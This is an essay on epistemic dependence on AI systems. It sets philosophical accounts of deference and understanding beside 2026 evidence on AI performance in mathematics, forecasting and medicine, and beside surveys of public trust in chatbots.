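# Epistemic dependence on AI systems that explain the world better than humans do

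## What does it mean to depend on a source that knows more than you?

Epistemic dependence means believing something on the word of a source whose reasons you do not have or could not assess. Nearly everyone who believes that smoking causes lung cancer is in this position. Few have read the studies, and fewer could judge whether the statistics are sound. They learned it from a doctor, a teacher or the warning on a cigarette packet. People now get beliefs in much the same way from AI systems, especially chatbots, which run on large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary prose). Some of these answers are better than the person asking could have worked out, and on some subjects they may become better than any person could work out.

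Social epistemology, the part of philosophy concerned with how people get knowledge from one another, studies this kind of dependence. Shevchenko (2024), in *On epistemic dependence*, notes that Plato, Aquinas and al-Farabi all stressed how much people owe to teachers and authoritative texts, and that Descartes and Kant later emphasized the individual's own reasoning instead. One of the first papers mainly about dependence on other people, by the philosopher John Hardwig, appeared only in 1985.

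### Why believe someone whose reasons you don't have?

Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* by admitting that he believes a huge number of things for which he has no evidence. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but life is too short to gather it for all of them. Does that make him irrational?

Hardwig argues that a person can rationally believe a claim without having evidence for it. Suppose A has evidence for a claim, p, and B has none. B knows that A has carried out the long inquiry the question calls for, so B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig concludes that B can rationally believe p, even if B has not done the inquiry, could not do it, cannot judge A's evidence and might not even understand it. He gives relativity as an example from his own life. He struggled with freshman calculus and suspects that he could never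 follow the mathematics of relativity, however long he tried.

The main support for the view that B is rational comes from the consequences of denying it. If B is irrational, so is almost everyone about almost everything outside their own line of work. People would also become less rational as their society learned more, because there would be more relevant evidence that no single person has. Hardwig considers this absurd, and it is hard to disagree.

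B's reasons are unusual, though, because they concern A and support p only through A. Learning that A has a case for p doesn't strengthen that case, and a chain of people vouching for one another has to end with someone who has examined the evidence for p. An obvious reply is that an expert's opinion is itself evidence, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. Hardwig resists this in a footnote but doesn't quite settle the question. He adds that B's reasons depend on A's either way, and most of his later points require only that.

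Hardwig grants that B can avoid this dependence on a few subjects of his choosing by studying them until he can judge for himself. If he tried this with every subject, he would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs". Checking up on experts doesn't restore independence either. A patient who asks her doctor which cardiologist is good now relies on the doctor as well. She can raise objections with the cardiologist, but only someone with his training can tell whether they are good ones, and she may have to drop an objection that still seems sound to her.

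A layperson may refuse to defer to an expert if she has grounds to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig says that if the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend belief or admit that she is choosing a side on grounds that are not rational.

Scientists also depend on what others know. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent roughly 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team measured some 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was reached. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have done the theoretical work that gave the experiment much of its point. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously", without holding the evidence, or only the group knows it,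 and he leaves the choice to the reader.

These arguments make a good case for deferring to people who really are better informed, but they offer much less guidance on how B can find them. Hardwig concedes that a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious quacks, and he calls the practical problem of picking out the best experts "often excruciating". He also claims that even a second-rate expert will serve B better than B's own opinion, but this helps B only if the person he picked is in fact better informed, not just confident.

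### Authorities, experts and things one merely relies on

An epistemic authority is a source substantially better placed than a given person to reach the truth in a given field. A chemistry teacher is an authority for her pupils but probably not for a research chemist. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) states the test from the believer's perspective: someone's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what she believes than by working it out myself. Lange (2025) explains in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that experts must be better informed in their field than most of the community, so a person can be an authority for somebody without being an expert.

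Lange argues that some AI systems already qualify as authorities, though not everyone would use that word. In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) points out that philosophers usually define testimony, roughly one person telling another something, so that the speaker must intend to communicate. Present AI systems probably have no intentions. Bell therefore models them as if they were human testifiers, while watching for places where the comparison fails. On Zagzebski's simpler view, a satnav can be authoritative because being better placed is enough. That seems right for most practical purposes, since how often a chatbot's answers are correct matters more to its user than whether it "knows" anything in the full sense.

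Deference is adopting a source's answer because the source gave it. Philosophers disagree about whether that answer should replace one's own reasons (preemption) or be weighed alongside them (the total evidence view).

Relying on a source means acting as if it will be right, as people do with satnavs. Trust adds the expectation that the source is accountable to you and can let you down. A driver whose satnav sends her into a ploughed field will be annoyed, but if a friend knowingly sent her there, she would have a grievance. Bell notes that philosophers often treat trust as possible only between persons, and Zagzebski agrees that this personal side makes human authority stronger than a navigation system's. Many people who say they trust chatbots may mean only that they rely on them. Those who mean it literally expect something a chatbot may be unable to give, since it is unclear how a chatbot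 could be accountable to anyone.

Trust in a source is warranted when the reasons for it track how reliable the source is on the question asked. Liking the source's manner is not such a reason, and neither is its success on an unrelated question.

### A proof, tomorrow's rain and an old war

How someone could get the right kind of grounds depends a great deal on what they are asking. Suppose someone asks the same AI system whether a mathematical proof is valid, how likely it is to rain tomorrow, and why the First World War broke out.

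The proof can be checked immediately. A trained reader can confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones, regardless of who wrote them. If the proof is written in a formal language, a small program can check it. A reader who has worked through the proof understands the reasons herself and no longer depends on the system. This only works for someone who can read the proof. A person who shares Hardwig's trouble with calculus would have to trust a mathematician or the checking program, so calling something "checkable" always means that somebody can check it soon and with reasonable effort.

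Rain forecasts can be checked over many cases. If the system gives a 70 percent chance of rain and the day stays dry, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong. But if it gave 70 percent on a hundred days, about seventy of them should have been wet, and if only forty were, something is wrong with the forecasts. Forecasters call a match between stated confidence and results "calibration". A user who knows from its record that the system is well calibrated has good grounds for relying on tomorrow's forecast, even though she doesn't know how the system arrived at it and can't check it today.

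No later event will settle which explanation of the First World War is right, because nobody can rerun the summer of 1914 without the assassination in Sarajevo and see whether war breaks out anyway. A telegram from an archive can show that an explanation is wrong, but several explanations may fit every document that historians have.

### What an explanation adds

The question about rain calls for a prediction, while the question about the war calls for an explanation, which is more demanding. A falling barometer predicts rain well but doesn't explain it, and pushing the needle back up won't stop the rain. Explaining an event means identifying what it depended on, which commits the explainer to claims about what would have happened if things had been different. *Explanation, understanding, and control* (Smith 2014) builds this into an account of understanding, in which a person who understands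 why something is so has a successful explanation in mind and can use it to form sensible plans across a range of conditions.

A good forecasting record is only limited evidence that a system's explanations are correct. If a system has predicted rain correctly for years, that is some evidence for its explanation of the weather, but a very good barometer would have the same record without explaining anything.

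Knowing that something is so differs from understanding why, which means grasping the reason well enough to answer new questions about it. *Understanding and Testimony*, by Hazlett, discusses a stock example in which a woman learns that faulty wiring burned her house down but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. A fire officer could have told her the fact in one sentence. Many philosophers say that she doesn't understand why the house burned down, and that telling her things could never give her that understanding in the way it gave her the fact.

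Zagzebski holds that people can take moral beliefs from an authority but not moral understanding, though others can help them towards it. According to Hazlett, her wider reason is that understanding involves seeing how parts relate to one another and to a whole, which a mind may hold as something like a map or a diagram instead of a list of statements. Alison Hills, whom Hazlett also discusses, ties understanding to abilities, such as following an explanation and drawing conclusions about similar cases, and thinks that these come from practice. On that view, telling someone things will not make her understand, just as it will not make her able to swim. In *Moral testimony* (2019), Hills accordingly distinguishes two kinds of teaching. In transmission the pupil takes the teacher's word and gets second-hand knowledge, while propagation leaves her with first-hand knowledge.

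Hazlett is not convinced, because he thinks the abilities result from understanding and are not part of it. A person can explain climate change, and say what would follow if people burned less fuel, because she already understands it. He also says that abilities don't always need practice. The cook Jacques Pépin teaches people to judge how well done a steak is by comparing it with the muscle under their thumb, and the method works the first time. Hazlett's main objection is that his opponents reduce explaining to one person asserting one sentence, when people who explain also use comparisons, take questions and ask some back.

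That seems a fair objection to the claim that understanding cannot pass between people at all. It leaves standing the more modest claim that understanding takes more work from the listener than a fact does. This matters here because a chatbot can continue the exchange for as long as its user has patience. Shevchenko retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Benoit Gaultier about a "neuromedia" device that gives its owner instant, reliable access to information. Gaultier thinks she ends up without the understanding she would otherwise have had. A system that explains is a harder case than that device, because some of its users might understand more after using it.

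Following a proof properly involves checking it, but a reader can follow a clear account of why war broke out in 1914 without checking whether it is true. She can use it to answer questions she had never considered and be wrong each time because the account is wrong. This may feel to her just like understanding. So even someone who has worked through the explanation, and could now give it to somebody else, still depends on the source to have got it right.

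### When the source is a machine

Human experts specialize. Hardwig's patient asks a cardiologist about her heart but would not ask him about the July crisis of 1914. A chatbot answers questions about the proof, the rain and the war in the same even prose, and a user who has seen it get the proof right has learned very little about how reliable it is on history. It also fills several roles at once. Bell imagines a scientist who has one language model summarize an unfamiliar literature, suggest improvements to his paper and chat about the work as a lab mate would. Because the same model does all three, a mistake in its summary may well reappear when he discusses the work with it.

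One AI system answers millions of people, so a single flaw can give all of them the same false belief. A neighbor who asked the same system can't offer an independent second opinion. A doctor's wrong idea, by contrast, harms her own patients, and another doctor may not share it. Encyclopedias posed some of this risk because they covered many subjects and had many readers, but specialists wrote the entries and other specialists could correct them.

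An AI system that is better than every human in a field poses the greatest challenge to Hardwig's account. A layperson can normally check on an expert by asking someone else who knows the subject. If the system outdoes everyone, no person can fill that role, and a second AI system would itself need someone to vouch for it. Hardwig identifies experts by their sustained inquiry, which outsiders can often observe even when they can't follow it. It is unclear what could replace that evidence for a machine whose route to its answer nobody understands. This hardly matters for a mathematical proof, because people can check the written steps. For a rain forecast, they can check the system's past record. Someone who accepts its explanation of why a war broke out can do neither, and would be relying mostly on its success at other things.

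## Do AI systems already explain the world better than people?

Hardwig's account works least well for a system that knows more about a subject than anyone alive. Whether such a system exists yet depends on what "better than people" means, and people use the phrase for at least three claims. One is that the system does better than its user, which is a low bar if the user has never studied the subject. Another is that it gets the right answer more often than the best human. The most ambitious is that it explains why the answer is right better than any human could. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

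In chess, the strongest AI systems find better moves than people do but don't explain them. A computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind announced in 2017, learned the game by playing against itself and soon became far stronger than any human. It produces a move and a number for how good the position is. A grandmaster who would lose to it every time can still tell a pupil that the bishop belongs on the long diagonal because Black has no pawns left in front of the king. AlphaZero doesn't give reasons like this, so people have to work them out by studying its games.

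Language models do give reasons in words, but someone has to judge whether those reasons are good, which is harder than counting wins in a game.

### Mathematics

The strongest recent evidence comes from mathematics. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge with ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organizers found that leading models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, confidently wrote proofs for all ten, but experts judged only two correct. An unreleased OpenAI model seems to have done better. The company at one point thought that six of its ten attempts were probably right, although mathematicians found possible gaps in at least one of those. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are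 correct without expert review.

By October there was more AI mathematics than anyone could read. On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They claim progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). On average, each result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot. Some of the problems were famous. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that one result, related to the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, would have earned a human an "instant Fields Medal", as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports.

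About 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen more to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

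Seventeen out of 722 is a small share, but it includes only problems someone had already noticed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the results without a Lean proof, which are more than half of the total.

When specialists have tried and failed to solve an open problem, a machine-checked proof from the model is about as good as evidence gets that it did better than they did on that problem. This may not show that the model is better than the best mathematicians overall, and the most obvious worry is selection. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, so the release covers fewer than one in ten of them. Sutherland wants the company to publish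 the failures too.

The model's failures do little to weaken the claim that it can outdo people. A mathematician who made progress on a tenth of the open problems she was given, across most of the subject, would be the most productive in history. The failures matter much more to someone with a new proof that nobody has checked. If the model also wrote confident proofs for the problems it got wrong, as the models in First Proof did, then its unchecked proofs are much less reliable than the published collection suggests. OpenAI may know whether the model did this, but outsiders can't tell.

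There is also some doubt about how much of the work the model did itself. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's response that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can run the model themselves.

In September, a dispute had already broken out over credit for a solution OpenAI had announced to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow and carries a million-dollar prize. According to Infobae, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. The dispute affects how far the proof shows a model outdoing people, because finishing an argument they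 had nearly completed is a smaller achievement than producing one from nothing. It has no bearing on whether the proof is valid.

### Can a proof be right and explain nothing?

Mathematicians usually want a proof to show why a theorem is true, as well as that it is true. The four color theorem says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through well over a thousand cases. Hardly anyone now doubts the theorem, but the list of cases does little to explain why four colors are enough.

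Many of the complaints about the new AI proofs are that they are hard to understand. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes AI labs' papers as "almost impenetrable to human minds". Infobae collected reactions to the October release. Melissa Lee, of Monash University, wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of their favorite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, was kinder and thought the texts he looked at did a better job of citing other people's work.

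These are a few people's impressions of a few papers. Nobody seems to have systematically compared the manuscripts with papers by humans, many of which are also very hard to read. Still, if the model explained mathematics better than mathematicians do, a specialist would presumably learn something from a paper on her favorite problem.

The Navier-Stokes solution came as a paper for people to read and a Lean proof for a computer to check, but a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians can be fairly confident in the answer, but those who read the paper to learn why it is true are relying on an argument that no computer has checked.

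OpenAI announced three more results on October 26. It released the model's output for two of them, and experts are still working out what it means. The third concerns whether Yang-Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has kept it private while five physicists decide what to do with it. The physicists have said they would first like to be convinced that it is correct. Nobody outside that group can judge the proof or learn from it.

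AI systems can now answer some mathematical questions that no person had answered. There is little sign yet that they explain the answers better than people do, and there are many complaints that they explain them worse. This could change quickly, since OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases, and writing clearly looks easier than solving a major open problem such as the Riemann hypothesis.

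### Forecasting

Forecasts take longer to check than proofs, but over hundreds of questions it becomes fairly clear who is good at making them.

Metaculus is a website where people predict events and receive scores once the outcome is known. On September 5, 2026, an AI won its seasonal cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. Other AIs finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centers. Entrants scored higher the closer their predictions were to the truth and the longer they stayed close. Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four startups that had together raised more than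 $15 million.

This is impressive, but a single cup is weak evidence that AI forecasts better than the best people. With hundreds of entrants, luck plays a part in who comes first. The humans who enter are not necessarily the world's best, and the contest only covers forecasts about four months ahead. Some of the developers have also done well by betting. One of them turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, but this is also weak evidence because people who lose their bets rarely get written about.

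Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the summer 2026 round by only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the 2026 round.

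The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on different questions. The institute found that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records, and that one system had outperformed their median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he takes "parity" to mean that the scores are statistically indistinguishable. He has been working with an AI forecasting company, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the Metaculus numbers support his view.

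Only the best AI systems therefore seem level with the best people, rather than better than them, at least on questions that resolve within months. When Wilson combined all 274 bots into one team, the team lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized forecasters. These ordinary models may well still be better than the average user, but tournaments between bots and professionals don't test that.

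### Predicting what happens and knowing what causes it

AI forecasters can write out the reasoning behind their numbers, which helps them persuade clients. But the contests score only the numbers, so a bot or a human could win with bad reasoning.

One way to test whether a forecaster understands causes is to ask what would happen if something changed. Suppose someone wants to know in 2025 whether voting for the Democrats hurts the economy. Astral Codex Ten points out that it isn't enough to ask whether a weak economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win in 2026. A forecaster could correctly answer yes even if the Democrats do no harm, because voters might turn to them when the economy is already bad, and it might stay bad. To answer the original question, she has to compare a Democratic win with a Republican one while everything else stays the same.

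AI systems have a much weaker record here. In tests in about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, than on ordinary ones. Today's systems are probably better, but researchers at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that they still expect top human forecasters to be ahead. At least one company tries to identify causes by having its AI combine many conditional forecasts, though no studies show how well this works. The institute is now trying to measure causal forecasting with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can load a saved game, change exactly one thing and watch what happens, which they can't do with an election.

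A forecaster with good average scores can also be bad at a particular subject. Earlier in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, such as Navier-Stokes, before the end of the year. One such miss isn't strong evidence of a weakness, but Astral Codex Ten says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts attribute this to a single run of related errors. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past, works poorly for AI. Either way, a user who trusted these systems about AI because of their record on oil prices would have been misled.

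### Medicine

Researchers were claiming that AI outperformed doctors well before chatbots became popular. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of these claims rest on poor evidence. In a typical study, researchers trained a program on part of a set of medical records or images and tested it on the rest. Some then asked clinicians to judge the same cases using only the information the program had. This comparison was fair in that both had the same information, but a doctor who is unsure about a scan can normally examine the patient, read her history or order another test.

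Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review of studies that claimed AI had surpassed clinicians. Only a tiny fraction of those studies had a design that could reliably support the claim, and even these often had a high risk of bias. The review doesn't show that doctors are better, and it mostly covers older programs built for a single task, so it can't settle how the newest language models compare.

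It is also a mistake to infer that an AI system that is good at one medical task will be good at another. A program that detects pneumonia well on chest scans may do badly with rarer diseases or with scans from a different group of patients. Lack and colleagues call this inference a "fallacy of composition". People make the same inference about each other, but with some justification, because a doctor who is good at reading one kind of scan has usually had training in the others.

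Better trials could establish that an AI system diagnoses more accurately than doctors without showing that it explains anything. Lack and colleagues, following the philosopher Alex John London, compare such systems to drugs. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because good trials show that patients who take them get better. A doctor could reasonably use a diagnostic system that had been tested in similar trials even if it gave no reasons, whereas a fluent explanation wouldn't make up for missing trials.

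### Where nobody can mark the answers

The evidence that AI has caught up with people gets weaker as answers get harder to check.

| Field | Can someone check the answer? | Does AI match or beat the best people at getting it right? | Does it explain better than they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes, by playing | Yes, beyond serious doubt | No, chess programs give moves and scores |
| Mathematics with a machine-checked proof | Yes, a computer checks each step | Strong evidence on some open problems | Little sign of it; several mathematicians found papers hard to follow |
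| Mathematics without one | Yes, but experts need time | Promising, with known errors | Little sign of it |
| Forecasts a few months ahead | Yes, over many questions | Good evidence that the top systems are level | Contests don't test it |
| Conditional and long-range forecasts | Only partly, or after years | Weak on conditional questions; little evidence on long-range ones | Unknown |
| Medical diagnosis | Often, but sometimes slowly | Weak evidence for many claims of superiority | Unknown |
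| Causes in history and politics | Only in part | No agreed test | Unknown |
| Ethics | No agreed way | No agreed test | Unknown |

Part of the reason is that nobody can demonstrate superiority without a way to score explanations. An AI system might already explain the outbreak of the First World War better than any historian, and it isn't obvious how anyone would find out. If that were the whole reason, we could learn nothing from the lower rows of the table about how good the systems are.

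But checkable answers also help developers build better systems. Forecasting companies give a bot a snapshot of old data, ask it about events that have since happened and adjust its instructions when it gets them wrong. They can repeat this as often as they like. Nobody can do the same for the causes of the First World War, because there is no established answer to check the bot's against. So there is some reason to expect AI systems to be worse at such questions, as well as harder to evaluate on them.

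Skill might still carry over from one field to another. De Neufville used to doubt that language models could produce insights near the limits of human knowledge, but their success on open mathematical problems helped change his mind. However, systems that did well at forecasting whether an event would happen did worse at conditional forecasts of whether it would happen if another event did. Going from mathematics to history is a much larger step, so skill in one may not carry over to the other.

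On historical questions, a chatbot can probably give most users more accurate dates and a fuller list of the relevant treaties than they could come up with themselves, and anyone with a library can check these. It is harder to check how a chatbot divides blame for the First World War between Germany's military planning and Russia's mobilization. Historians could rate human and AI accounts without knowing which was which, but they might reward good prose or agreement with their own views. In politics, later events can refute some claims about what a policy will do, but they rarely show what would have happened without it.

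Answers to ethical questions are even harder to assess, because no later event could show that an answer about euthanasia was right, and philosophers disagree about whether such questions have right answers at all. A chatbot can raise an argument that its user had never considered, which makes it better than her in one useful respect. But to claim that it is better than the best human, we would first have to identify that person, and ethics has nothing like chess ratings or forecasting scores for doing so.

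## How do people come to rely on AI for what they believe?

Many people already ask chatbots about history, politics and ethics and believe the answers, though nobody has shown that chatbots understand these subjects better than people do. Polls differ on how many people trust AI because they survey different groups and because "trusting AI" can mean believing a chatbot's answer, trusting the company behind it or expecting the technology to do more good than harm.

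### How many people trust chatbots?

Some of the highest figures for trust in chatbots come from *Global Dialogues*, online discussions and surveys that the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project holds every two months with about 1,000 people around the world. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that in 2025 participants trusted chatbots more than faith leaders, civil servants or corporations. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher.

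The number people usually repeat from these surveys, 58 percent, is almost certainly the share who trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports it that way, and says 28 percent trusted elected officials to do the same. The Collective Intelligence Project writes instead that 58 percent of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. But its own *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that the survey asked people how far they trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, and scored other groups in the same way. The survey doesn't seem to have asked anyone to choose between a chatbot and a politician.

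We can't tell from two separate percentages how many people trust one thing more than another. If 58 percent trust chatbots and 28 percent trust their representatives, at least 30 percent trust chatbots but not their representatives. The share who trust chatbots more could be much higher, since someone can trust both and still trust one more, but there is no reason for it to be exactly 58 percent.

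The figure also varies, so "about half" is a safer summary than 58 percent. Zarinah Agnew, the lab's research director, reports trust in chatbots at 56.6 percent, in faith and community leaders at 44.2 percent and in AI companies at 34.6 percent. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* combines three rounds and gives 50 percent for chatbots.

It is also unclear how well the participants represent the world. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) reports that Prolific, the company that recruited them, set a quota for each region based on its share of the world's population. If Southeast Asia has 8.5 percent of the world's people, its quota is 8.5 percent of the participants. In regions where Prolific struggled to find people, it took whoever signed up first. Participants spent about half an hour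 online, using one of seven languages.

This gets the regions right, but people who sign up for online research are probably more enthusiastic about technology than their neighbors. About half of them said they used AI every day by choice. Some of their enthusiasm may still be typical of where they live. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies, where most of the world lives, trust AI more than people in rich countries, even after controlling for age and education.

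Americans are much warier. Forty percent think AI will harm society, and 59 percent don't trust companies to manage it responsibly, according to a Pew Research Center survey reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Yet Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on the same survey, found that about half of adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. In 2024 only a third had ever used one, although Pew worded the question differently then.

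People trust AI even less for news. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories for its 2026 Digital News Report, according to the University of Oxford. Only 20 percent trusted chatbots' answers, while 37 percent trusted news overall, according to NUNS's *2026 Digital News Report* (2026), a summary by a Serbian journalists' association. The same summary puts trust in chatbots' answers at 6 percent in the UK. But 44 percent of people who actively use chatbots for news trust what they get, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026).

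### Why use can rise while trust stays low

The simplest explanation is that many people who distrust chatbots don't use them. About 10 percent of people in the Reuters Institute's survey get news from a chatbot each week. If 44 percent of them trust the answers, compared with 20 percent of everyone surveyed, then only about 17 percent of non-users do. Use could double without most people changing their minds. Using chatbots probably makes people trust them, and trusting people are probably more likely to try them, but we can't separate the two effects with this survey.

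The same person can also hold both attitudes. In the Global Dialogues, people trusted chatbots far more than they trusted the companies that make them. Someone can think a company is greedy and still believe that its chatbot will convert a recipe from ounces to grams correctly. Polls about the industry are therefore weak evidence of whether people will believe a chatbot's answers.

People may also rely on a chatbot without trusting it, because asking is quick and a mistake would do little harm. This is more worrying when a mistake could do serious harm. In a King's College London survey, one in seven British adults said they had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a family doctor or another National Health Service provider (Bowthorpe, 2026, *One in seven use chatbots instead of contacting GP*). Three-quarters of respondents wanted regulators to formally approve AI tools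 before anyone uses them in patient care.

General wariness also does not necessarily make people check particular answers. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a study of a chatbot that helps voters compare political parties. Most interviewees already knew something about the limitations of language models, but few questioned what the chatbot told them. One had never used a language model and had expressed a negative view of AI in the survey, but trusted this chatbot because it seemed competent.

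In the survey that went with the interviews, 56 percent of participants gave the chatbot at least six out of seven for how accurately it presented different perspectives. But people mostly use such a tool because they don't already know where the parties stand, so many of them can't have been well placed to judge whether it was accurate or only seemed so. A pollster who asked the skeptical interviewee about AI in general would have learned almost nothing about how that person would act when using the chatbot.

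### From code to marriage

People mostly begin with practical questions. According to Pew Research Center, Americans most often use chatbots to search for information, which about four in ten adults do, and for tasks at work. Only 13 percent use them for news. The pattern is similar for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that about 40 percent of Claude conversations concerned software development.

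Programmers often notice mistakes in code quickly because the program doesn't work. Suppose a chatbot is right 95 percent of the time about code and 60 percent of the time about what has gone wrong in people's marriages. A programmer who uses it every day can learn from experience how reliable it is about code, but not about marriages. If she judges the chatbot by the mistakes she has noticed, she will expect it to be right 95 percent of the time about her marriage too.

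Asking the AI more questions about her marriage won't correct her, because its mistakes there don't produce an error message. It may even make her more confident, since each answer that sounds sensible will feel like another success, although she never found out whether it was correct.

Someone who has found a chatbot reliable about code may mistakenly trust it as much about her marriage. This mistake is easier to make with a chatbot than with a colleague, who would probably admit that he only knows about code and suggest that she ask someone else about her husband.

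It is harder to establish how often people carry trust over from answers they can check to answers they can't. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations one at a time, so they couldn't see whether a programmer who came to trust a chatbot about her code later trusted it about her marriage. An experiment could give some people a chatbot that gets easily checked questions right and others a chatbot that gets them wrong, then have both groups ask questions whose answers they can't check. If the first group accepted more of those answers, that would be good evidence that trust had carried over.

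### The easiest source to ask

Many people turn to chatbots because they are quick. People who use them for news like this speed, the summaries of complicated stories, and the chance to ask for a translation or a follow-up, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. These advantages have little to do with whether the answers are true. Someone who wants to know why two countries are fighting could read three long articles, but a chatbot will give her four paragraphs in a few seconds and explain any of them again if she asks.

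Checking an answer removes much of that advantage. The Reuters Institute found that 42 percent of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original stories. The Decoder puts it at 4 percent, but 42 is more likely to be right because GIJN quotes it directly from the report. The 4 percent might be a share of everyone surveyed, since a tenth of them use chatbots for news each week and 42 percent of a tenth is about 4 percent. By either figure, most users don't regularly click through, and people may well exaggerate how often they do.

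People can easily get into the habit of not checking a chatbot's answers. When someone checks an answer and finds it right, the five minutes she spent seem wasted. After this has happened ten times, it is reasonable for her to check less. But once she stops checking, she also stops collecting evidence about whether the chatbot is still reliable, or whether it is reliable on the new topics she asks about. If it gets worse, she will probably be slow to notice, and she may get worse at spotting errors without practice.

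Anybody who uses an encyclopedia faces the same temptation. A chatbot makes the temptation stronger because it covers so many subjects, and a user can start relying on it for a new one without ever deciding to trust it there. Sharma and colleagues count "habitual checking" with the AI as a mild sign of dependence. In severe cases, people consulted Claude before almost everything they did. One summary mentions users asking whether to shower or eat first. Anthropic reports that severe dependence appeared in only about one in 2,500 conversations.

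### Something that talks like a person

Unlike a reference book, a chatbot responds to what each reader says. People respond to this even when they know they are talking to an AI. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports that about 70 percent of participants in one round of the Global Dialogues used AI for emotional support, although most didn't believe that it cared about them. More than a third had felt that an AI really understood their emotions or seemed conscious. When Agnew and her colleagues asked what had given that impression, one participant wrote that the AI had slowly started changing its tone, and 49 people agreed.

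Feeling understood may affect whether people believe an explanation of why interest rates rose, even though it is a poor reason to believe one. We normally decide whether to believe other people partly by judging whether they know the subject and whether they mean well. A chatbot that remembers that its user is worried about her mortgage, and mentions it kindly, can seem to mean well whether or not it has any intentions.

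PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment on health advice with 1,502 American adults. People trusted human nurses more than the AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more than its apparent source. The researchers worked with a company developing an "AI nurse" and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterward.

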